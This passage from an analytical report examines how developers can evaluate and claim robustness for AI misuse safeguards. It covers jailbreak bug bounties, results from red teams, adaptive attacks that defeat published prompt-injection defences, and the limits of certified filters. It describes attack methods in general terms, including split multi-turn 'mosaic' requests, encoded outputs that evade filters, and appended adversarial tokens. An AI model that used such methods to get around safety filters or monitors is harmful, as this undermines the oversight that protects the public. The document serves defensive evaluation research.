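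Counting people avoids the assumption about hours. If each of the 183 made an independent attempt and all failed, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1.6% of similar people, or 16 in 1,000, would succeed with similar effort under the same rules. Cunningham and colleagues give no headcount for the production campaign, so we can't do the same calculation for it.

The reason participants stopped also matters. People leave a bounty when the likely reward no longer seems worth their time, and the most skilled often have better-paid work to return to. A developer should decide in advance when each campaign will end and report every campaign. Otherwise it could patch the system after each successful attack, start counting hours again, and always have a period without successes to cite.

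### Experts outside the bounty

In the two-stage campaign, participants sent 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that made the model answer every question in as much detail as an unprotected model would. According to a footnote, experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The footnote is consistent with the bounty result, which was about the people who took part, but it rules out any claim that the system had no universal jailbreaks or that skilled attackers could not find them. It also documents a red team missing a weakness, which developers rarely publish.

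This affects the production system as well. Its campaign used similar rules and about a third as many queries. If the larger campaign could miss universal jailbreaks that existed, the smaller one could too, and its clean result should lower our estimate of the risk by less than the hours suggest. Cunningham and colleagues do not report whether the same experts tried the production system. With what they do report, a developer could say:

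> Participants in a bug bounty with a top reward of $35,000 spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking this system. One found an attack that got the system to answer at least six of eight target questions in half the detail of an unprotected model, and no one found an attack that got it to answer all eight. Experts with automated tools have found universal jailbreaks for an earlier version, and the bug bounty does not show that such experts would fail against the current one.

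### The UK institute's times

Expert red teams usually succeed, so they produce a different kind of number, the time they took to succeed. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested advanced models since November 2023, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public account of the trends. Between model generations, the time its red teamers took to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

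This increase is good evidence that the safeguards improved. It may even understate the improvement, since the team was probably at least as experienced by the later test. But the times come from successful searches, so they cannot support a claim about the minimum time a search would take.

The trend also varies by subject and company. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* says that the institute found universal jailbreaks in every advanced model it tested, and that the remaining weaknesses lay mostly outside heavily defended areas such as biology. A developer could not cite the 40-fold figure for its own model, or for a subject the institute had not tested.

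AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in a few hours, while bounty participants spent 1,736 hours without finding one. The models, the people and the definition of a universal jailbreak all differed, so the gap between the two results could be neither a contradiction nor a huge improvement.

### Anthropic's models in 2026

SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic ran an external bug bounty for more than 1,000 hours before releasing Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, and that the bounty produced no universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the discovery rate is still about one per 330 hours. Once a model is public, a few thousand people can exceed the bounty's total hours by trying for an hour each.

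SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after the launch, and that the company replied that it was not a real one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that a jailbreak technique then prompted US export controls, and that by 1 July Anthropic had brought the model back with a new classifier that blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases". The bounty result may still have been accurate, since it concerned only universal jailbreaks, but a narrower technique was evidently enough to cause serious concern.

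Anthropic has since proposed a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, with four components: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily attackers can obtain it. A count of universal jailbreaks mainly reflects the second component.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports tests of the model's cyber safeguards by outside companies. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. On its own, this result cannot exclude a rate of one universal jailbreak per 25 hours of testing. Another company, 10a Labs, ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing an attacker could use as a weapon. An automated attacker from Gray Swan obtained useful information on two of 200 questions, both about topics with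 legitimate and harmful uses.

Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed them and concluded that in all 11 the model had given only help that its policy allows. In four cases, however, the testers got a working exploit after adding a second, less capable model. Anthropic expects that less capable models would get comparable results on their own, in which case Fable 5.1 contributed little. That argument is reasonable, but the card presents it as an expectation, not a test result. A safety case that cites the 74 hours should include the four exploits and explain why they do not count.

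Anthropic replaced the model in November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so these results no longer describe the current version.

### Bounty prices as a measure of cost

If Anthropic offers $35,000 for a universal jailbreak and nobody claims it, does an attack cost at least $35,000?

There is good reason to think an unclaimed bounty shows that breaking the system costs at least as much as the reward. Anyone who can break it for less, including people the developer has never heard of, could profit by claiming the reward. Participants pay for their own time, tools and failed attempts, so an unclaimed reward reflects costs that an estimate based on API charges leaves out. Bounty hunters also work legally and with the developer's help, whereas a criminal has to avoid bans and investigation. If bounty hunters don't find the reward worth pursuing, a criminal's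 costs may be higher still.

The main weakness in this argument is that participants are paid for success, not effort. If a researcher's time is worth $100 an hour and they see a 10% chance of winning $35,000, their expected reward is $3,500, so it makes sense to stop after 35 hours. The prize could remain unclaimed even if a jailbreak would have taken 100 hours, or $10,000 of the researcher's time. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic paid participants about $92,000, not counting the surveys, for an estimated 4,720 hours of work, or roughly $20 an hour. That rate is unlikely to hold the attention of many leading experts.

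Rewards can also be far higher than the cost of finding a jailbreak. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for the last-generation system in an average of 27 hours each. Top rewards in the 2026 study ranged from $25,000 to $35,000 depending on the campaign, and even $25,000 for 27 hours is more than $900 an hour. The developer sets the reward according to its budget and how much it wants the information, so a higher reward does not by itself mean a stronger system.

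An attacker may also be able to use a jailbreak that someone else found. If the finder posts it online, the next person can use a jailbreak that cost $35,000 to find for almost nothing.

The arguments against are stronger, at least for bounties run like these. A paid reward shows that one participant was willing to do the work for that amount or less, while an unpaid one shows that participants did not succeed before they gave up or the campaign ended, which is much weaker than a cost threshold. The published campaigns don't show how much the price matters, because Anthropic changed the reward along with the system, the questions and the rules. A developer could find out by keeping the other three fixed, opening the bounty to more people, and raising the reward in steps until somebody claims it.

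## Attackers who adapt and attack types nobody has tested

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which attacks a test included. It assumes that later attacks come from the same process, with the same people or programs following the same rules. An adaptive attacker breaks that assumption by changing the attack in response to the defence.

### When the attack process changes

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* treats a red team as a process that produces inputs, and examines how likely that process is to produce one that leads to catastrophe. A test can bound that probability. But users may try inputs the red team never considered, or search with more resources, so their chance of success can be very different. For example, participants in Anthropic's bounty missed universal jailbreaks that outside experts found.

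Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured such a difference by running two automated attack programs against Vicuna-7B, a small open model, protected by a guard model (a classifier that screens prompts and responses). Each program made three attempts at each of 100 harmful requests. The first succeeded in 3% of its 300 attempts (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 5.6%). The second succeeded in 19%, even though it tried only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. The 3% figure was correct for the first program, but a developer who cited it as the success rate of "automated attacks" would have understated the second program's rate by a factor of about six.

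A result of zero is just as fragile. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, sent 100 harmful requests to four small open models without a jailbreak and got no harmful answers, which gives an upper bound of 3%. They then tried 18 known jailbreak templates. Three of the four models gave at least one harmful answer to every request. (Some of the increase comes from repetition, because they sampled 100 answers for each pairing of request and template.)

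### Defences that failed when attackers targeted them

Researchers had already seen this happen with image classifiers. In the early 2010s they found that slightly altered pictures could make a classifier give the wrong label, and many teams published defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers regularly broke these defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting altered images in a single 2017 paper. One defence, training the classifier on attacks optimised against it as it learned, did give meaningful protection, but only against the kinds of attack used in training.

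Nasr and colleagues argue that people who evaluate language models have overlooked this history. Evaluators usually replay a fixed set of old attack prompts or run a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence. In October 2025 the team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, retested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

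| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | above 95% |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on known attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on known attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate filter | above 90% |
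| PIGuard | Separate filter | 71% |
| MELON | Hidden check | 95% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | above 80% (a different measure) |

Ten of the 12 attack success rates are above 90%. The MELON figure is for attackers who knew exactly how the defence worked, but attackers without that knowledge still succeeded 76% of the time. Fixed attacks had succeeded against MetaSecAlign only 2% of the time. More than 500 people also attacked the defences in an online competition. On a subset of the tests, they collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

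These results are strong evidence against testing defences by replaying old attacks, but less direct evidence about misuse. Most of the 12 defences are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI system reads while working for someone else. Only RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, so their figures can't support a claim about the minimum resources an attacker would need.

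Later studies agree that adaptive attacks succeed more often than fixed ones, but not on how much more often. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) cites another team that also reached 100% attack success against Circuit Breakers. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) averaged the success rates of the strongest attack on each of several defences. On one small model, the average was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, while on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign all did well against fixed attacks, but adaptive ones succeeded up to 50% of the time. That is still far below the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reported for MetaSecAlign, so a developer's claim to have tested with adaptive attacks is incomplete unless it states who adapted them and how much effort they put in.

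### More effort, new combinations and new classes

An attacker may succeed where testers failed by putting more effort into known methods, combining them in a new way, or inventing a new class of attack. A developer can learn much more in advance about the first two than about the third.

**More effort with known methods** is the easiest to study, because the developer can run a longer test. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes adaptive campaigns of 500 rounds against systems meant to keep text confidential. The strongest defences that relied on the model itself held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely. A 200-round test would not have revealed these failures, and a curve fitted to its results probably would not have predicted them.

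**New combinations of known methods** are harder because there are so many. A random sample like FAR.AI's can bound the share of combinations that work, but not how often the combinations an expert chooses would work. Nasr and colleagues say they applied existing ideas carefully and needed no fundamentally new attack. The developers of those 12 defences could therefore have found most of the weaknesses themselves.

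Developers cannot sample wholly new classes of attack, since nobody has a list of them. For example, a developer who has tested an assistant only with text has no evidence about attacks through images. A mathematical guarantee over all inputs would cover new classes, but such guarantees have strict conditions. Without such a guarantee, the developer can only look at how often its search still finds something new.

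### Estimating the chance of a new type

Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the probability of something never seen before while working on German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. For a red team, the Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next find is of a new type ≈ types found exactly once ÷ total finds.

If the team found many attack types only once, it nearly missed each of them, so it probably missed others.

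Suppose a red team has recorded 200 successful attacks and sorted them into ten types. Six types account for 196 of the attacks, and the other four appeared once each. If the team carries on in the same way, an estimated 4/200, or about 2%, of its next successful attacks will be of a new type. This is a share of successful attacks, so it does not measure how often attacks succeed or how much harm a new type could do. If the developer blocks all ten known types completely, every later success will be of a new type.

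With 200 finds, the estimate is also imprecise. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for N independent finds. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/N + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) / N).

For 200 finds and 95% confidence, this comes to 0.36, so the true chance could be as high as 38%. Guaranteeing an error below one percentage point would take about 260,000 finds. The formula covers the worst case, and typical errors are smaller, but *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) warns that the estimate has extremely high variance.

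A bigger problem for a safety case is that the estimate holds only while the search process stays the same. If one team member automates the most common attack and records 800 more successes with it, the estimate falls from 2% to 0.4%, although nobody has looked anywhere new. If the team then hires someone with a different background, three of that person's first five finds might be new types, even though the earlier estimate was reasonable for the old team.

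Automated red teams are especially likely to produce estimates that are too low, because they tend to repeat similar attacks. *AutoPI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's attack program GPT-Red settled on a narrow class of strategies when trained against a single defence. Few attack types would appear exactly once in the results of such a program, so the Good–Turing estimate would look reassuring. *AutoPI* recommends that evaluators report both the success rate and the number of techniques they covered.

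The estimate already has a use in fuzzing, the automated testing of software with huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, compares a tester to an ecologist who counts species in a rainforest and wants to know how many remain undiscovered. Each kind of program behaviour, harmless or not, counts as a species, so the method works even if the tester has found no flaws. A flaw would then be a new species, so the chance of finding one is no higher than the chance of finding any new species. Böhme checked the estimates on six programs over a combined 8.2 months of fuzzing and found them reasonably accurate, even though the fuzzer adapted to its results.

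According to Böhme (2018), in *Assurances in Software Testing*, the estimate applies only to attackers whose resources and tools are no better than the tester's, and only to flaws that the fuzzer can reach and recognise. If a flaw in a phone app appears only when the battery is low, and the fuzzer can't simulate a low battery, the estimate does not cover it.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects such estimates for fuzzing because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw, and because the discoveries are not independent. Both objections apply at least as strongly to jailbreaks. Dividing the ten types in the example more finely, so that 30 types appeared exactly once, would raise the estimate from 2% to 15% on the same evidence.

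Researchers have used Good–Turing methods to estimate how much a language model knows beyond what its answers have shown. A red team could apply them to its own records if it defined the attack types before starting. A high estimate would be a good reason to keep searching, but a low one would be weak evidence that the search was complete, because a narrow search also produces low estimates.

### When one method defeats several layers

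Developers usually combine several safeguards. Multiplying their failure rates to estimate how often all of them fail together assumes that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time, which under this assumption would all fail together once in ten billion times.

Safeguards rarely fail independently. Nuclear engineers design layers of protection to be independent so that a single cause can't defeat several at once, as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) explains. In software, Knight and Leveson found that programs written separately to the same specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because programmers make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts their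 result and a more recent one, in which a majority vote among programs from five AI models improved reliability by less than half as much as independence would predict.

For two layers that face the same attacks and let through shares p₁ and p₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share that gets past both as

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. If each layer lets through 10%, then 1% gets past both when ρ is 0, 5.5% when ρ is 0.5, and 10% when ρ is 1. In the last case the second layer adds nothing. An attacker has every reason to look for methods that work on both layers, so a correlation measured with one set of attacks may be too low for the next.

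Alotaibi and Ahmed compared predicted and actual attack success rates for six safeguards used together on Vicuna-7B. When they attacked each safeguard separately, between 65% and 75% of attempts succeeded. Multiplying the six rates gives a prediction of 14% for the combination. A more careful prediction, which counts only the requests on which all six had failed separately, gives 47%. When they attacked the six together, 57% of attempts succeeded.

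Multiplying the rates does so badly here partly because all six safeguards protect the same model. Each rate already includes the model's refusals, so multiplying counts them six times. Some requests were also easier to get answered than others under every safeguard, and this explained most of the overlap between failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed could not show that any two safeguards shared a weakness beyond these differences between requests.

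Adding the guard model as a seventh layer reduced the success rate to 2.3%, but the guard alone reduced it to 3%. Almost all of the protection therefore came from the guard, which let through 19% of the other program's attacks. The seven layers together refused 83% of a set of harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard alone.

The study used small, old models, so its percentages won't apply to a commercial product, but developers should still follow its method of attacking the complete system and reporting that result. Without evidence about correlation, a developer can claim little more than that the combination is about as strong as its strongest layer. Four pairs of safeguards that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested did no better than that.

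### Learning from adaptive tests

Adaptive tests can distinguish strong defences from weak ones, so their results can be worth citing even though many defences have been broken. In the 500-round campaigns, every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, while a filter on the system's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks were not independent, however. If they came from 30 full campaigns, the 95% upper bound on the chance that another such campaign succeeds is about 10%. A filter can also probably recognise confidential text more easily than dangerous advice, which can take many forms.

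A failed attack is informative only if the attacker was capable of succeeding. *RAISED* (2026) reports testing a defence against prompt injection with an adaptive attack program that, in most configurations, never had any success to learn from. The paper limits its claim to fixed attacks because "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness". A developer can check that an attack program or human red team is capable by first running it against a weaker version, such as the same system with a safeguard switched off.

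The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's results depend on its members, instructions, number of rounds and tools, and that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) notes that an automated attacker's model and search procedure also affect which failures it finds. A developer should therefore use several kinds of attacker and report the worst result.

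### Held-out attack families

A developer can also simulate a new class of attack by building or training the safeguard without one known family of attacks, then testing it on that family. The developer repeats this for each of the other families. The difference between results on familiar and withheld families shows how well the protection carries over to new kinds of attack.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a system's confidential instructions on four hidden families of attacks, with about 1,000 attacks in each. The detector caught every attack in three families and 99.9% in the fourth. This is an excellent result on a narrow task, but it covers only four families, however many attacks each contains. Even if the four were a random sample of all families, the 95% upper bound on the share of families that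 defeat the detector would be 1 − 0.05^(1/4), or 53%. In fact, researchers had already published all four, and an attacker who invents a new family will try to make it different.

Testing a model on attack families left out of its training can expose problems that tests on familiar attacks miss. *AutoPI* cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model on extra attacks that clustered around two templates. The success rate of an unseen family rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, so the training had made the model slightly weaker against attacks it had not been trained on.

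### Claims limited by class and date

A developer can also say exactly which attacks its claim covers. *COHORT* (2026), a cybersecurity study, limits its figures to scripted attackers and lists what they leave out, including attackers who change their plans after seeing the defence, techniques missing from a standard catalogue, and computers that don't run Linux. A misuse claim could do the same and add an expiry date. With invented details, it might read:

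> In May 2026, four outside experts who knew how our safeguards work each spent 80 hours attacking version 4.1 of our assistant with all safeguards running. They used five listed classes of attack, alone and in combination. None found a universal jailbreak, although each had found one within ten hours when we switched the classifiers off. The claim covers only text conversations and those five classes. It expires on 31 August 2026, or earlier if we retrain the model, change a classifier, accept a new type of input, or learn of a successful attack from another class.

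Retraining should end the robustness claim, even if the developer follows the same recipe, because identically trained models can break on different jailbreaks (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026).

The expiry date should depend on how quickly new classes of attack appear. Suppose the developer learned of four in the past year. If they keep appearing at that average rate, the chance of at least one more is 28% within a month and 63% within three months. The claim above would then probably be out of date before 31 August, so the conditions for ending it early matter more than the date. Those conditions work only if the developer notices new attacks after release and responds to them.

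A safety case has to cover all the attackers in its scope, including those who use a class of attack that isn't on the list. The developer needs a separate argument for those attackers. The developer might argue that novices are unlikely to invent a new class of attack, which is plausible until someone else publishes one that novices can copy.

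## Mathematical guarantees and their conditions

Unlike testing, a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried, so in principle it could support a claim about every attacker. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee for safeguards. A worst-case guarantee holds for every input in a defined set, such as every prompt that adds up to 20 words to a known request. An average guarantee limits how often a safeguard fails on inputs from a particular source. Both hold only under conditions that an attacker may be able to break.

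### Certified filtering

Some automated attacks add a string of odd-looking text to a harmful request so that the model or its filter no longer recognises it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, proposed a defence called erase-and-check:

1. Run a filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token (a word or part of a word) and run the filter again. Then delete the last two, and so on up to a chosen limit.
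3. Block the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

Suppose a harmful request has ten tokens, the attacker adds three more to the end, and the limit is three. The filter checks four versions of the prompt, with zero, one, two and three tokens removed from the end. The last version is the original request, so if the filter flags that request, it blocks the attack whatever the three added tokens were. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the four checks cover about 33 trillion possible three-token endings. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker adds a fourth token or words the request differently.

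Kumar and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 92% on AdvBench's 520 harmful requests, using the language model Llama 2 as the filter and a limit of 20 tokens. A small classifier trained for the task reached 100% on 120 requests. Both are ordinary test results, because they measure how often the filter recognises undisguised requests. The proof only extends them to the disguised versions. By the rule of three, zero misses in 120 requests is still compatible with a miss rate of 2.5%. The Llama 2 filter missed 8% of the requests before any attack, and an attacker can choose requests that it misses.

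The method also covers text inserted elsewhere in the prompt, but this takes many more checks. The small classifier needed 28 seconds per prompt to rule out six added tokens scattered anywhere, in a test where prompts averaged about 14 tokens. The same guarantee for a 1,000-token prompt would require more than a quadrillion checks. Each added check also creates another chance of flagging a harmless prompt by mistake, although the Llama 2 version still passed 97% of harmless prompts when checking for added endings of up to 20 tokens.

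### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, a method from research on image classifiers, makes many randomly altered copies of an input and takes a majority vote over the model's outputs for them. In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) alter a prompt by hiding some of its tokens at random.

For example, suppose a harmful prompt has ten tokens and each copy keeps a random three. An attacker who replaces one token affects only the 30% of copies that include it. If the filter would flag 95% of copies of the original prompt, it must flag at least 65% of copies of the altered one, so the majority vote still blocks the prompt. This holds whichever token the attacker replaces and whatever the replacement is. Two replacements could affect 53% of copies, which is enough to overturn the vote.

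Keeping more tokens makes the system more useful but weakens the guarantee. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the model scored 68% on a general-knowledge exam when given 70% of the tokens and 34% when given 10% (guessing gives about 25%). At 70%, a single replacement affects 70% of the copies, so the argument above gives no guarantee. The paper reports certificates at that setting, but its theorem states a looser condition than its proof derives. A reviewer who receives a certificate in a safety case should check the proof as well as the number.

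SmoothLLM, the best-known method of this type for language models, changes random characters in each copy. Its original guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this assumption on two small open models and found that the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. One of their fitted curves levels off at 1.3% instead of reaching zero.

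Some work replaces "always fails" with "fails at least 95% of the time", or whatever percentage the measurements support. This is more realistic, but it estimates the percentage by averaging over many attack prompts, while the guarantee requires the percentage to hold for each one. If 5% of attack prompts survived any change and the rest never did, the average failure rate would still be 95%, but no amount of voting would stop the 5% that survived.

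A "guaranteed" defence from May 2026 has a similar condition. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, scramble each copy, repair the text with a paraphrase or similar rewrite, and then vote. They prove that N copies will stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε if the model refuses a single copy with probability at least

1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / (2N)).

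For a majority vote among ten copies to stop an attack 95% of the time, the model must already refuse 89% of single copies. With 100 copies, 62% is enough. If the model refuses fewer than half of single copies, voting helps the attacker. At a 40% refusal rate, for example, a vote among 100 copies refuses the attack only about 3% of the time. The theorem is sound, but applying it requires measuring the single-copy refusal rate for each attack, which is impossible for attacks that do not exist yet.

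Small votes cannot support a certificate at all. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, calculate what a system can conclude when all N copies of a prompt get the same verdict. The lower end of the two-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for that verdict's true share is

0.025^(1/N).

This is 48% for five copies and 54% for six. With fewer than six copies, even a unanimous vote therefore can't establish that most copies would get that verdict. (With a one-sided bound, five are enough.)

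### Domain certification

In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) proved a guarantee that limits the chance of an off-topic response, whatever the prompt. It is meant for assistants with a narrow job, such as answering medical questions. The system combines a capable main model with a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted topic.

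1. The main model writes a response to the user's prompt.
2. The system calculates how likely the guide model would be to write the same response without seeing the prompt.
3. If the main model's probability is higher than the guide's by more than a set factor per token, the system rejects the response. It can try again up to T times before it declines to answer.

An attacker can manipulate the main model through the prompt, but the guide's probabilities stay the same. For every prompt, therefore,

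probability of a given response ≤ T × (factor per token)^(length) × guide's probability.

Suppose the guide gives each token of a ten-token off-topic answer a probability of one in 1,000. If the permitted factor is 100 per token and the system tries once, the bound is (100/1,000)¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

To meet the guarantee, the system also rejects good answers. The main model in the medical experiment scored 73.4% on a set of research questions. When Emde and colleagues counted only the correct answers that the system would have let through, the score fell to 66.7% with a bound of one in 100,000 for every off-topic response in their test set, and to 47.7% with a bound of one in ten billion.

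The bound also covers only one exact wording. The chance of any off-topic response is the sum of the chances of each one, which Emde and colleagues call intractable to compute. If a harmful answer could be worded in a trillion ways, each with a bound of one in ten billion, the bounds would add up to 100, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The same problem affects their example of a company that handles ten requests per second and accepts one off-topic response a year. They suggest a bound of about one in a billion, which works for one particular response, but a list of 1,000 unwanted responses would require a bound about 1,000 times lower on each.

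For misuse, the bigger obstacle is that harmful answers are often on topic. The medical assistant's off-topic test questions covered subjects like geography, but dangerous biology shares much of its vocabulary with legitimate medicine. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a small guide model usually can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. Domain certification could help a company support a claim that its tax chatbot will not explain explosives, but a general-purpose assistant has no narrow topic to restrict it to.

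### Guarantees about the average

Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, offer an average guarantee. Their guardrail is an ordinary language model with instructions to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. They look for instructions that let through as many harmless inputs as possible while missing no more than a chosen share of attacks. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

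1. Generate 20 candidate sets of instructions, using training data only.
2. Run each candidate on a separate collection of labelled attacks, the calibration set, and calculate an upper bound on its miss rate.
3. Discard every candidate whose bound is above the target.
4. Of those left, choose the one that passes the most harmless inputs.

With 20 candidate guardrails, one may do well by luck. The researchers therefore calculate each bound at 99.5% confidence, so that the chance that any of the 20 bounds is wrong is at most 10%. They can then claim with 90% confidence that the chosen guardrail misses no more than the target share of future attacks from the same source. The method is "distribution-free", meaning it assumes nothing about what the attacks look like, though it does assume that the calibration attacks and the future ones are independent draws from one source.

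The calibration sets contained between 140 and 903 attacks. With 149 attacks, a candidate can miss at most five (3.4%) and still meet a 10% target; with 903, it can miss 67 (7.4%). The paper's targets were 10%, 20% and 30%, which would be far too high for a safeguard against weapons misuse. With 20 candidates, a 1% target would require at least 528 attacks without a miss, and a target of one in 1,000 would require about 5,300.

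On held-out data, every certified guardrail in the main tests stayed within its target. The simpler method produced no certifiable guardrail in 4 of 12 prompt-injection settings, while the method that rewrites the instructions in response to earlier results produced one in all 12. Tighter targets could block more harmless inputs. On one dataset, a guardrail with a 10% target passed only 58% of harmless inputs, compared with 86% for a 30% target.

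Rewriting instructions after each test would normally spoil the calibration set, because the candidates would gradually overfit to it. Jawad and colleagues prevent this by restricting the information the search gets from each check and stopping when a fixed allowance runs out. Developers who patch a classifier and rerun the same test have the same problem, so they could use this technique without the rest of the method.

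The paper states that its guarantee does not cover adaptive adversaries, and that a change in the attack mix, the users or the underlying model can invalidate it. The researchers did test up to 100 variations of each of 30 attacks. Their strictest guardrail let through at least one variation of no more than two attacks, while a guardrail optimised without a risk target let through at least one variation of about 80% of them. This is encouraging, but two out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of almost 20%. Every guardrail also faced the same variations, so the attacks were not adapted to the guardrail being tested.

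### Limits on what any filter can do

Better mathematics will not remove all of these conditions, because some results show that a perfect filter is impossible. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) considers a filter that judges text by its meaning. If a model can write arbitrary programs, the filter would have to decide what each program does, and Rice's theorem shows that no algorithm can do this correctly for every program. The paper also points out that a model that can follow instructions could give its answer in a code that the user can read and the filter cannot.

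The theorem rules out a filter that classifies every program correctly, but a filter can still block everything it can't verify, including many harmless answers. A developer can also restrict a system to responses approved in advance. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and not rely on a filter's classifications alone.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) studies filters that use less computing power than the model they protect. It assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computation to solve and can't be rushed. Under this assumption, some models can be given harmful prompts that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones, because the model has enough time to work out the hidden request and the filter does not. The paper also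 proves a related result for filters on outputs. Filters run on all traffic, so developers want them to use little computing power, which makes the condition realistic. The results don't rule out a filter with as much computing power as the model, or safeguards built into the model itself.

Both papers show that successful attacks exist, but neither estimates how hard they are to find or how many people could find them. A developer with a general-purpose model and an external filter that takes little compute to run therefore has good reason not to claim that the filter stops every possible attack. The developer could still claim that a novice would need at least 40 hours to get past the filter, if it had the evidence.

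### From strings to harmful help

The guarantees in this section apply to strings of text or the scores a classifier gives them, but a safety case is about harmful help. A user can get the same help with a request in completely different words.

Pratap and colleagues tested attacks that do not fit a certificate's assumptions. They tried 100 jailbreak prompts in fluent, ordinary language on six open models, with and without defences. Without a defence, 13.3% of attempts succeeded, all on two of the models. With erase-and-check, 13.2% succeeded, whether the defence erased up to 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. This does not contradict the theorem, because these prompts had no added ending to erase. With SmoothLLM, the average was 15.2%, and on one model success rose from 24% to 38%. That rise may be chance, since it was the largest increase in 30 comparisons, but there is no sign that the defence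 helped overall.

An attacker can also divide a request into parts that look harmless separately. Glukhov and colleagues call these mosaic prompts. A filter that checks one message at a time may judge every message correctly and still let the attacker assemble the answer. In a separate test by Pratap and colleagues, attackers spread requests over four messages, and 42% of 6,000 conversations ended in a jailbreak. Four of the models had refused every single-message attack, but the four-message attacks succeeded against them at rates from 5% to 76%.

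A monitor checked those conversations using a decision rule with a proof that it detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The proof assumes that an attack raises the harmfulness scores of individual messages. The monitor flagged 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the conversations in which no attack succeeded, so the attacks apparently did not raise those scores. Pratap and colleagues chose this rule themselves, and the monitor's designers had reported much better results on a different set of split requests. The failure therefore shows that the assumption can be false, but it does not show that monitoring whole conversations is useless.

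To turn a certificate into a claim about harm, a developer would need a complete description of the texts that provide harmful help, including every combination of them. Nobody has one for weapons or cyberattacks. A certificate can still support a narrow part of a safety case. With invented details, the claim might read:

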